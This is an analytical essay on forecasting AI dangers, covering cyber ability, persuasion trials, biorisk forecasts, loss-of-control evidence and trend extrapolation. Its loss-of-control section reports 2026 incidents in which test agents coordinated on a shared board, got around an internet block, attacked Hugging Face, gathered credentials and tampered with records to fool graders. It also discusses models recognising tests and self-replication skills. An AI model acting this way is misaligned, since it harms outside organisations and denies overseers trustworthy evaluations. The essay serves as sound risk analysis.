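A Critical model is dangerous only if someone can use it for an attack or if it attacks on its own. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further filters in case the model doesn't refuse. Safeguards also matter less once open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have similar abilities. In 2025, these models trailed the best closed ones by six to ten months on cyber tasks. AISI later found a smaller gap, but cautioned that open models might not match the latest jumps in ability as quickly.

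There are signs of harm outside the laboratory. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, which also describes a major AI-fuelled attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Some of the increase may come from victims becoming quicker to suspect AI. Taking a benefits service offline is also far less harmful than causing mass death. To kill many people, an attacker would probably have to disable a service such as power or water across a large area and keep it disabled while engineers tried to restore it. Cooling Tower tests a small part of this, but no cyber range includes engineers trying to restore the service.

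### Persuasion: more claims per minute

To test persuasion, researchers have to measure changes in people, whereas they can test hacking by checking whether a computer was broken into. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, online survey participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

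| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Of the 275 people who tried to persuade others in the first two experiments, none had an estimated effect as large as the average for AI. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations.

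AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how much people's views changed. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making false claims.

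The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, those who talked to Claude gave 21p more on average and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more. People were giving away real money, but at most £1, which is a very small sacrifice.

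### Does persuasion lead to power?

One argument for a low ceiling is that AI slowed to human speed persuaded only about as well as a well-prepared debater, so it showed no sign of an eloquence that people can't resist. Making more claims may also bring diminishing returns. The slowed-down AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the full-speed AI about 37, and the full-speed AI's impact was 4.2 points higher. Impact rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so tripling the number again, to more than 110, might add only about four more points. A reader in a typical 14-minute conversation would then have to take in about eight claims a minute.

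But even if there is a limit to how much one conversation can persuade someone, an AI system can hold millions of conversations at once and return to the same people the next day. AI may also be more persuasive in settings other than text chats with strangers. Nobody in these experiments had known or trusted the AI for months, as many chatbot users have.

The effect of a single conversation with AI also mostly fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The fundraising chats had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. No one has tested whether repeated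 conversations would maintain or increase the effect.

Political control would also require reaching many voters, and few would spend 14 minutes debating policy with a campaign's chatbot unless someone paid them. If a campaign persuaded 2% of voters to have one of these conversations, and each kept a shift of 1.9 points, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.04 points on a 100-point scale. Some of the people whose opinions shifted would still vote the same way.

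Chatbot companies don't face this problem, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to their products every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such a company could gain influence by deciding which positions its models promote. This seems a more plausible way to gain lasting power than using a persuasive campaign bot, and it depends more on the company's market share than on how persuasive its model is.

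In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system may need to persuade only one person, such as an engineer who can approve its request for wider access, and a temporary change of mind could be enough. But the engineer would have professional reasons to refuse, might have colleagues checking the decision, and would probably know that the request came from an AI. An average shift in opinion about British policy is poor evidence of how often such a person would give in.

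### Where experts agree

Experts seem to agree most about biology. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one.

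The institute's chief executive has said that superforecasters and domain experts are relatively aligned on biological and cyber risks from AI, although the institute had not yet published its cyber research at the time. In the institute's *Conditional Trees*, by contrast, the experts gave far higher estimates of extinction risk than the superforecasters did.

Forecasters have less to disagree about when the outcome is narrower. Someone forecasting a deadly epidemic in 2028 can start from past epidemics and laboratory accidents, without taking a view on whether AI will have its own goals or what civilisation would look like in 2090. Evidence from an earlier tournament is consistent with this. Superforecasters generally gave lower estimates of biological catastrophe than specialists did, but Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that the gap was smallest, at 1%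 against 0.85%, for natural pathogens, whose outbreaks have the longest historical record.

Narrow outcomes are also easier to test. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial while it was still under way. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that the range of the forecasters' estimates of biological risk narrowed notably after they learned the results and saw one another's forecasts. Because they received both at once, it is hard to know how much of the convergence came from the evidence and how much from moving towards the group.

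The choice of experts may explain part of the contrast too. Those in *Conditional Trees* were all already worried about AI, whereas biologists and biosecurity specialists may think more like superforecasters whatever the question. Separating the two explanations would require asking the same people about both a large epidemic and extinction. The pathogen question in *Conditional Trees* hints that the outcome being forecast matters, because the two groups drew different conclusions about extinction from the same biological news.

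Agreement among forecasters also doesn't make a forecast accurate. The forecasters expected 12% of the trial's internet group and 27% of its AI group to complete the central tasks. They overestimated both figures, and greatly overestimated how much AI would help. In cyber, by contrast, AISI underestimated AI when it expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved through 2026.

Persuasion is the hardest of the three to forecast, because people who accept the same experimental results can still disagree about what counts as political control. A question with a countable answer would help, such as how many voters change their choice after talking to a chatbot and keep the new choice on election day. Answering it would require a trial that follows ordinary, unpaid users until they vote and lets them talk to the chatbot as often as they like.

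## Acting outside human control

A loss of control usually requires an AI system that is both able and inclined to act against its operators' wishes, and no single test measures both. Evaluators test ability by telling a system to do something, such as copy itself to another computer, and recording whether it succeeds. They test inclination by giving the system the opportunity without the instruction and recording whether it tries.

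The two properties combine in four ways. Three of the examples below come from OpenAI's internal tests and training in 2026.

| | Inclined | Not inclined |
|---|---|---|
| **Able** | Agents that attacked Hugging Face in July during a security test | Agents that came across the same attack and refused to join, one of them because it was "clearly unethical" |
| **Not able** | An agent that tried on 8 May to get around a block on internet access and failed | Models from 2023, which succeeded at about 5% of the UK AI Security Institute's self-replication tests, with no evidence that any tried it unprompted |

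Most of the agents in the attack ran on one model, so the same model probably belongs in both cells of the top row. Its skill was much the same in every run, but its inclination varied with the task, the instructions and the other agents it met. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped because an action looked unauthorised, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". OpenAI also found that the tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than 100-fold when the same test used ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. A chart can show a model's ability as one point, but showing its inclination would require a point for every setting, and nobody can list all the settings in advance.

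Failed attempts can serve as early warnings because they show what an AI is inclined to do before it is able to do it. On 8 May, an agent had a spreadsheet task that it could not finish offline. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, other agents had managed to reach the internet by 26 May.

### Skill at self-replication

UK AISI tests whether models have the skills to copy themselves. The tests cover separate parts of the job, such as obtaining computing power, copying out a model's weights, and keeping a copy running on a new machine. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the success rate on these tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

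The institute warns that the skills are improving "only in controlled, simplified environments". Its tests simulate outside services, such as payment processors, where possible. A copy outside the tests would have to pay real bills and avoid people looking for it.

Models with the same 60% average could also have very different chances of completing the whole job. Suppose the job has four parts. A model that succeeds at each part 60% of the time, independently, completes all four about 13% of the time. A model that succeeds at three parts 80% of the time and always fails the fourth also averages 60%, but it never completes the job. Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones. AISI argues that a model that can't do all the parts probably can't replicate by itself, but it does not claim that a model that can do them all would succeed at the whole job.

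Even a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying. AISI found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, but it had no evidence of models spontaneously doing this or trying to copy themselves. The July attack doesn't clearly change the finding about copying. OpenAI's account describes agents stealing credentials and running code on other companies' computers, which are useful steps towards self-replication, but it doesn't describe agents copying their own weights.

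### Tests that models recognise

A test of how an AI system tends to behave works only if the system behaves as it would outside the test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, reported in September 2025 that models were getting better at noticing when they were being tested. During one experimental OpenAI training run, the rate at which the model noticed this rose from 2% to 20.6%.

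To see why this matters, suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of cases when it doesn't notice a test, and never when it does. If it notices a share n of the tests, evaluators will see:

measured misbehaviour = r × (1 − n)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't notice and in none of the tests it does. Evaluators would measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8% if it noticed 2% of tests and 7.9% if it noticed 20.6%. Misbehaviour would seem to have fallen by about a fifth, although the model would be just as likely as before to misbehave unobserved. If it noticed 90% of tests, the measured rate would be 1%.

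Evaluators can't fix this just by discarding the tests that the model noticed. The remaining tests may be the ones that offer little temptation, and the model may have recognised some of them without saying so in its written reasoning. The 20.6% figure also comes from a single experimental run, so it is evidence that training can increase test-awareness, not an estimate of how often today's models notice tests.

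Models don't always behave better when they detect a test. In July, the agents had identified their task as a test, and they attacked another company partly because they were so focused on passing.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to show their full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and offline. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

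Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They had already worked out the answers by a shortcut, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check their method. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answer keys. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

The attack is strong evidence of ability, because the agents broke into the working systems of a real company. It also points to a strong disposition to chase a score, and to help other agents chase it, beyond the limits of the task. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon took part.

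The evidence of a desire for lasting power is weaker, but OpenAI saw some agents stop working on their own tasks and start collecting access and credentials for the group, and METR found agents that risked failing their tasks to gather information for the others. Many safety researchers expect capable systems to seek access and credentials because these are useful for almost any goal.

METR's conclusions are limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the agents' analysis but could not rule them out.

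Anthropic disclosed similar breaches on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest in April. A malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. These incidents are also evidence of ability, but the faulty set-up makes disposition harder to judge, because a model that attacks a real company after mistaking it for part of the exercise may be doing what its testers asked.

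In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. These results are evidence about the model's disposition, because the concern was how it used its abilities. The decision to shelve the release also suggests that a developer may now hold back a model for that reason.

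### Do these events count as warning shots?

The *Conditional Trees* study turned experts' fears into precise forecasting questions. Two of those questions, about deceptive and power-seeking AI, can now be compared with real events that happened after the study.

The answer to the deception question is "yes" if any one of three conditions is met by 2030. The wording in the table comes from McCaslin and colleagues.

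| Condition | Wording | The July attack | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A system from "one of the top three AI labs" | OpenAI's models | Yes, on most rankings |
| 1 | "some action, unintended by its designers" | An attack on a company outside the test | Yes |
| 1 | The action leads to "a fault analysis or inquiry" | OpenAI investigated | Yes |
| 1 | The inquiry reports that the AI "acted, or may have acted, deceptively towards its developers or deployers" | OpenAI describes "deception attempts" against automated graders | Depends on whether fooling a grader counts |
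| 2 | An unintended action causes at least $10,000 in damage | Two companies had to contain and repair breaches | Almost certainly, if repair costs count |
| 2 | An expert panel finds the AI was "concealing its plan from human observers" or deceiving them about it | METR found tampering aimed at the scorer, and one disguised change to Hugging Face's code | Unclear |
| 3 | A top lab publicly reports "deceptive" behaviour by a state-of-the-art system, "or something equivalent" | OpenAI's phrase "deception attempts" | Yes |

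The third condition is the weakest, but meeting it alone is enough to make the answer "yes". It doesn't require any damage or that any person be deceived, so a company could meet it by publishing an accurate report of a model lying in a laboratory exercise.

Whether the first condition is met depends on the words "towards its developers". OpenAI found that agents had tried to alter records of their work to trick automated graders, but found little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers. Developers use graders to learn what their models can do, so a false score would mislead the developers too, although a strict reader could say that a program can't be deceived. The question's definition of deception, which "can include concealment, and may be passive", also favours a "yes". Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) opens by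 reporting that agents "in some cases tried to conceal their behavior", and a reader who stopped there would probably think they were hiding it from people.

The second condition mentions "human observers", so fooling a grader is not enough. METR saw no agent whose stated reason for tampering with its records was to trick a human. However, one agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description, which a person there might have read. METR calls this "straightforwardly malicious and deceptive", but whether its three investigators count as "a panel of experts" also depends on how that phrase is read.

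The expert who suggested the question had a narrower version in which an AI system did something bad or deceptive "at deployment" and an analysis found that it wasn't a mistake. The published question dropped the deployment requirement. The July attack happened during a test and came mostly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so it would probably meet the published criteria but not the expert's.

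The power-seeking question counts only cases in which a developer tries "to disable or destroy" a system that cost at least $5 million, after the system shows one of seven behaviours. The internal model behind most of the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it almost certainly cost at least that much. One behaviour is that a system "autonomously engages in hacking/cyber attacks", which plainly happened. Another is trying to "circumvent attempts by its developers (or end users) to curtail its activities", and the agents got around the block on internet access.

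Other behaviours on the list are harder to judge. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which may or may not be "a large amount of compute resources". They also gained control of a group of OpenAI's computers, which counts as infiltrating "infrastructure" only if the word covers data centres as well as facilities like power stations. These doubts don't affect the result, because one behaviour is enough, and they matter less than the developer's response.

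| System | What it did | What the developer did | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal model | Led the attack on Hugging Face | Stopped all use of the model and locked away its weights | Yes, if this is "disabling" |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Took part in the same attack | Kept it in use | No |
| Anthropic's models | Broke into three organisations during faulty tests | Halted outside cyber tests and paused some training | No |
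| GPT-6.1 Astra | Went beyond its authorised scope in tests | Shelved its public release | No |

Two models took part in the same attack, but only the one that OpenAI shut down counts. A misbehaving model therefore triggers the warning only if its developer is careful enough to disable it. The wording also doesn't specify whether a temporary shutdown would be enough. The question measures a mixture of how AI systems behave and how their developers respond.

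Another question from the study required an event that killed at least 200 people or caused at least $2 billion in damage, followed by another at least two years later. Nothing known about the 2026 incidents comes close to that. One expert also imagined ordinarily trained agents commonly taking mildly power-seeking actions, such as giving deceptive answers or "messing with operators & reward functions". This is closer to what happened in July than either of the questions above, but McCaslin and colleagues never finished turning it into a question, which would have required deciding how often such actions must happen to be "common".

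The wording matters because the superforecasters expected a "yes" on power-seeking to raise their estimates of extinction risk 2.4-fold on average, and they may not have been picturing agents that attacked a company to understand an exam. Raising an estimate that much because the conditions were technically met could be an overreaction. But dismissing the attack because GPT-5.6 Sol stayed in use would ignore the behaviour the question was meant to detect.

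### A preview of lost control, or a failure of containment?

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" in its public summary, while in the technical report it published the same day it described an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of events.

One reason to treat the behaviour as a warning shot is how it arose. METR understood that nobody had built the internal model to demonstrate dangerous tendencies. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that probing off-limits systems and serious unauthorised communication both became more common as training went on. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards, which would have strengthened it. If ordinary training can produce agents that break rules to finish a task, more capable agents might do so where the stakes are higher.

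There is also strong evidence that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. An internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert traced suspicious activity to the same security test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning but wasn't running them on this test. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

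The test encouraged agents to persist. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task, a huge budget and no training in when to give up will keep looking for other approaches.

These explanations are compatible, since poor containment let the agents reach Hugging Face and their disposition led them to try. The disagreement is about what would happen after OpenAI fixed the containment. The 100-fold drop under ordinary settings suggests that careful deployment helps a great deal, but it may not be enough on its own. If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack an outside system under test conditions and 0.05% would under ordinary ones, the number of attackers would fall from 1,000 to ten. Ten might do little damage if they worked alone, but in July, agents that found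 the message board recruited others.

The other incidents are also mixed evidence. Anthropic's breaches make it harder to treat OpenAI's as a one-off, though they too involved faulty tests. The GPT-6.1 Astra incident is harder to blame on containment, because OpenAI's reported concern was that the model did not stay within its authorised scope. That report came after OpenAI had increased its training against this kind of behaviour, but it does not give the rate of such behaviour, so it does not show whether the training helped.

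A deeper investigation could narrow the disagreement. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's agreement with OpenAI left these questions out of its own investigation, so public information about how training contributed comes mainly from OpenAI.

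## When a trend can be extended

An AI system's disposition varies so much between settings that nobody can yet draw a trend line for it. Abilities are easier to chart, and when scores rise, people are tempted to extend the line. The fourth of the five premises, that scores will keep rising to the level a scenario requires, depends on extending it.

Someone might predict that AI will be able to do month-long tasks by June 2027, and that a catastrophe will therefore be possible that year. This prediction contains two claims. The first is that a measured score will reach a certain value by a certain date, which anyone can check in June 2027 if the test still works. The second is that reaching that value brings a catastrophe closer, which depends on a danger threshold. People could still disagree about the second claim even if the first came true.

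Some forecasters disagree about whether benchmarks measure progress towards high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any human work). Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the company Mechanize. According to Epoch's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected such AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But someone who doubts that benchmarks measure this progress could expect scores to rise just as fast and still think such AI is far off.

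### What an extrapolation needs

Suppose a measure reads 1, 2 and 4 in years 0, 1 and 2. The year it reaches 16 depends on what "continuing the trend" means.

| Assumption | Later readings | Year it reaches 16 |
|---|---|---|
| The value keeps doubling | 8, 16 | 4 |
| Each increase is one larger than the last | 7, 11, 16 | 5 |
| The last increase, 2, repeats | 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 | 8 |
| Growth levels off at 10 | – | Never |

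All four fit the three readings exactly. Drawing a straight line still involves a choice, because the answer depends on the scale. The readings are evenly spaced on a logarithmic chart, where a straight line reaches 16 in year 4. On an ordinary chart, a straight line through the last two readings reaches 16 in year 8. An extrapolation therefore needs a scale with meaningful steps, or at least a reason to expect steady growth on one scale rather than another.

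Extending a trend also requires an account of what drives the growth and what could stop it. A child who grows from 110 cm at age five to 140 cm at age ten is growing 6 cm a year, and at that rate would be 2.6 metres tall at thirty. Nobody would forecast this, because everyone knows that people stop growing, but the measurements from age five to ten don't show that.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. Spending on reinforcement learning is easy to multiply while it is small. If a company spends 1 unit out of 100 on it, a tenfold increase raises the total bill by only 9%. The next tenfold increase nearly doubles the bill, and the one after that multiplies it by more than five. If such cheap increases produced the fast trend,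 it should slow down, even if past scores show no sign of it. Epoch's index, however, was still rising at the faster pace in September 2026.

The other two requirements are a record of past predictions, which shows how far to trust the method, and a known danger threshold, which is necessary for the second claim. The main capability axes compare as follows.

| Axis | Meaningful steps | Mechanism | Record of predictions | Danger threshold |
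|---|---|---|---|---|
| General index | Only if all benchmarks follow the assumed curve | Partly understood | Short | None for the level |
| Time horizon | Yes for human working time, doubtful for ability | Partly understood | Longer, with errors in both directions | None for catastrophe, several for automating jobs or coding |
| AI research | Yes for a speed-up, no for the share that AI "leads" | A feedback loop of uncertain strength | Little | A condition for self-sustaining growth, with uncertain inputs |
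| Biology | Yes for uplift | Unclear | Forecasts for novices were too high | Described in words |
| Cyber | As for time horizon | More computing power per attempt helps | Short, and AISI's forecasts were too low | Described in words, and already reached according to OpenAI |
| Persuasion | Points on an opinion scale | More claims per conversation, with diminishing returns | Almost none | None |
| Acting outside control | No | Some training rewards rule-breaking | Almost none | None |

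None of them meets all four requirements. Cyber comes closest, but a model has already reached its threshold, so there is nothing left to forecast. Extending the cyber trend would be useful again if someone defined a higher threshold, such as the ability to keep a power grid down while engineers try to repair it.

### Slopes without natural units

In February 2026, Lizka Vaintrob argued that the slopes and bends in most charts of AI progress mean very little. She says she has no real background in benchmarking or statistics, but her argument requires little of either. A typical benchmark gives a model a varied set of tasks and scores it by the percentage it completes. Whoever picks the tasks therefore determines, usually without meaning to, how much progress each percentage point represents.

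A chart of test scores can bend because the questions are spread unevenly across difficulty levels. For example, a hypothetical test might have 100 questions at five levels of difficulty, with 60 of them at the third level.

| Year | Hardest level mastered | Questions at that level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| 3 | 3 | 60 | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 90% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 100% |

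The models master one more level every year, but on a chart of their scores they seem to make a breakthrough in year 3 and then stall.

Vaintrob uses FrontierMath as an example. If a model gains 20 percentage points on a set of 300 problems, it has solved 60 more of them. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have picked up one skill that 60 similar problems required. Someone has to read the problems to find out, and they are then using the benchmark as a collection of test cases rather than as a scale for measuring progress.

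Combining many benchmarks doesn't reassure her much, because their designers tend to make similar choices. Twenty benchmarks with the same trend might amount to only about three independent pieces of evidence. She therefore advises against using such scores to extend trend lines, to announce that progress has sped up, or to estimate what fraction of the way to AGI we have come.

She is less concerned about measures with natural units, including METR's time horizons, trials of how much faster people work with AI, and the profits an AI agent earns. Her argument therefore applies more strongly to extending a trend in benchmark scores than to extending the trend in time horizons. Lewis goes further and doubts that even hours are units of ability.

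Where a score has no natural unit, Vaintrob suggests other kinds of evidence:

- **Milestones.** People can record whether a model can do a particular thing yet, such as break into a defended network with no planted route. This needs no scale, but it gives no date for the next milestone.
- **Outputs side by side.** Readers can compare an old model's answer with a new one's and judge the difference for themselves. Their judgement may be sound, though they can't easily turn it into a forecast.
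- **Usage and economic data.** Figures on who uses AI, for what, and how much they would pay are closer to what people care about. They are also harder to collect and arrive later.

She also suggests splitting an important ability into many fairly independent skills and counting how many AI has acquired. If a dangerous task needed 20 such skills and models gained three a year, the count would give a rough date for when they could do the task, without needing a scale of difficulty. That date would be too early if the last few skills were much harder than the rest.

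One reader questioned whether natural units matter so much for prediction. The reader argued that a line that has stayed straight on an arbitrary scale may well continue to do so, and asked Vaintrob for a counterexample. This is a fair defence of using the trend to predict scores, because predicting next year's score requires only that the pattern continue. But people often choose a scale because it makes past results look straight, so only later results can test whether the trend holds. Even an accurate forecast of a score doesn't establish what the score means for the danger.

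### When would the horizon reach a month?

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, nearly 14 times as long. Since log₂(167/12) = 3.8, the horizon has to double 3.8 times to get there. METR's three doubling times from January 2026 give three dates:

- 89 days (the rate since 2024): 3.8 × 89 = 338 days, or January 2027
- 131 days (since 2023): 498 days, or June 2027
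- 196 days (since 2019): 745 days, or February 2028

These dates combine a 12-hour figure from after METR's March 2026 correction with doubling times from before it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the error had tended to raise strong models' horizons and lower those of weak models, so corrected doubling times would probably be a little longer and the dates a little later.

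Other reasonable choices also move the date. The table starts from the middle forecast, June 2027, and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 89 days | 5 months earlier |
| Doubling every 196 days | 8 months later |
| True starting horizon of 24 hours | 4 months earlier |
| True starting horizon of 6 hours | 4 months later |
| Only METR's private tasks count, which makes the starting horizon 7 h 11 min | 3 months later |
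| Doubling every 165 days, the rate since 2023 on METR's older tasks | 4 months later |
| 80% success instead of 50% | About 20 months later, by one reader's calculation |
| Growth levels off soon | Perhaps never |

The starting values of 6 and 24 hours reflect METR's uncertainty, which is often a factor of two, or one doubling, in either direction. The estimated doubling time also depends heavily on the tasks used to measure it. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because METR had changed its task suite. The new estimate covered fewer models, but they largely overlapped with the earlier set.

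In the LessWrong discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader extended the 80% trend at a doubling time of 125 days and got February 2029. That may be the better date for a scenario in which one mistake would expose the system, and even 80% could be too lenient.

The last row is the hardest to rule out. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's results up to December 2025. The horizon grows exponentially in one, faster than exponentially in two, and levels off in the fourth. All four fit the data about equally well, but the fourth almost never reaches a one-month horizon. A METR researcher objected that the alternatives would fit worse with results going back to 2019. The essay added those results and still found little difference in fit.

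METR prefers an exponential trend because it fitted the time horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear trend did. It rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of growth slowing and small changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling a lot. Both are good reasons not to publish a particular ceiling, but neither shows that there isn't one, because the early part of a curve that levels off looks just like an exponential.

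The forecast was also hard to check with the tests it was based on. METR's suite as of March 2026 had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so a 167-hour horizon would have been more than five times as long as the longest task. The longer tasks that METR added in November should help, if METR can establish how long they take people.

### Changing the threshold changes the date

A one-month time horizon is a convenient round figure that nobody has shown to be a danger threshold. The best-known attempt to link a time horizon to a consequence comes from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters estimate when a company will have an "Automated Coder" and how long a time horizon that system would need. A company has an Automated Coder if it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

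In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had lowered his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one. Going from one working year (about 2,000 hours) to three takes log₂ 3 = 1.6 doublings, so the change removes 1.6 doublings from the forecast. Starting again from 12 hours in February 2026:

| Required horizon | Doublings | Every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
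|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.8 | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| One year | 7.4 | November 2027 | September 2028 | January 2030 |
| Three years | 9.0 | April 2028 | April 2029 | November 2030 |

Lowering the requirement from three years to one brings the date forward by about five, seven or ten months, with no change in what any model can do.

Kokotajlo's requirement is for an 80% horizon, so the table shows the size of the effect, not his forecast. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over an hour, about 11 doublings short of a year. At his estimate of the current rate, four months per doubling, reaching a year would take until autumn 2029. His median date for the Automated Coder is mid-2028. He can expect it sooner because the group's model, as AI Futures Project describes it, allows the growth rate to change as AI automates research. His date therefore depends on this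 feedback as well as on the trend in horizons.

He lowered the requirement because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The same model was also one of the new data points that led the group to expect faster growth, so it changed the forecast in two ways. This can be legitimate, since a model may be more useful than its horizon suggested. But the threshold is then a judgement that forecasters revise as they see new models, and nobody measured it independently of the trend. If the next model disappoints them, they could raise the required horizon again.

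Very long horizons, such as those in the one-year and three-year rows, may not be much use as thresholds. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicted that horizons would stop being very meaningful beyond one month at 80% reliability, and that there would probably be no good tests for tasks that long.

### How past forecasts have done

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is unusually easy to grade because it contains many specific predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario was faster than its writers' median forecasts, so a grade below 100% is roughly what they should have expected.

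The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The group sorted its predictions by topic because seven of the 15 were about computing power. Without this grouping, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. That would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 at 65% of the scenario's pace, and between roughly May 2027 and July 2028 at 84%.

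Some of the individual grades are just as open to interpretation. METR's 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of the central trajectory in the group's original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the line on its published graph, which contained an error. The speed-up of AI research got a grade of only 17%. One of the forecasters explained on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had revised its estimate of the initial speed-up.

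Forecasters outside the group also made errors in both directions. In a survey about 2025, respondents overestimated models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, but expected AI companies to earn only about half of what they did. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that the 50% horizon on programming tasks with easily checked results was about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, while its author had expected it to be about four times as long.

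METR's trend underestimated later growth. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR published the method. If they had doubled every seven months, the rate METR had estimated for the whole period since 2019, they would have grown only 2.4-fold.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% |
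| Best SWE-bench Verified score by the end of 2025 (survey) | 88% | 81% |
| OpenAI reaches a $500 billion valuation (*AI 2027*) | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue for 2025 (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
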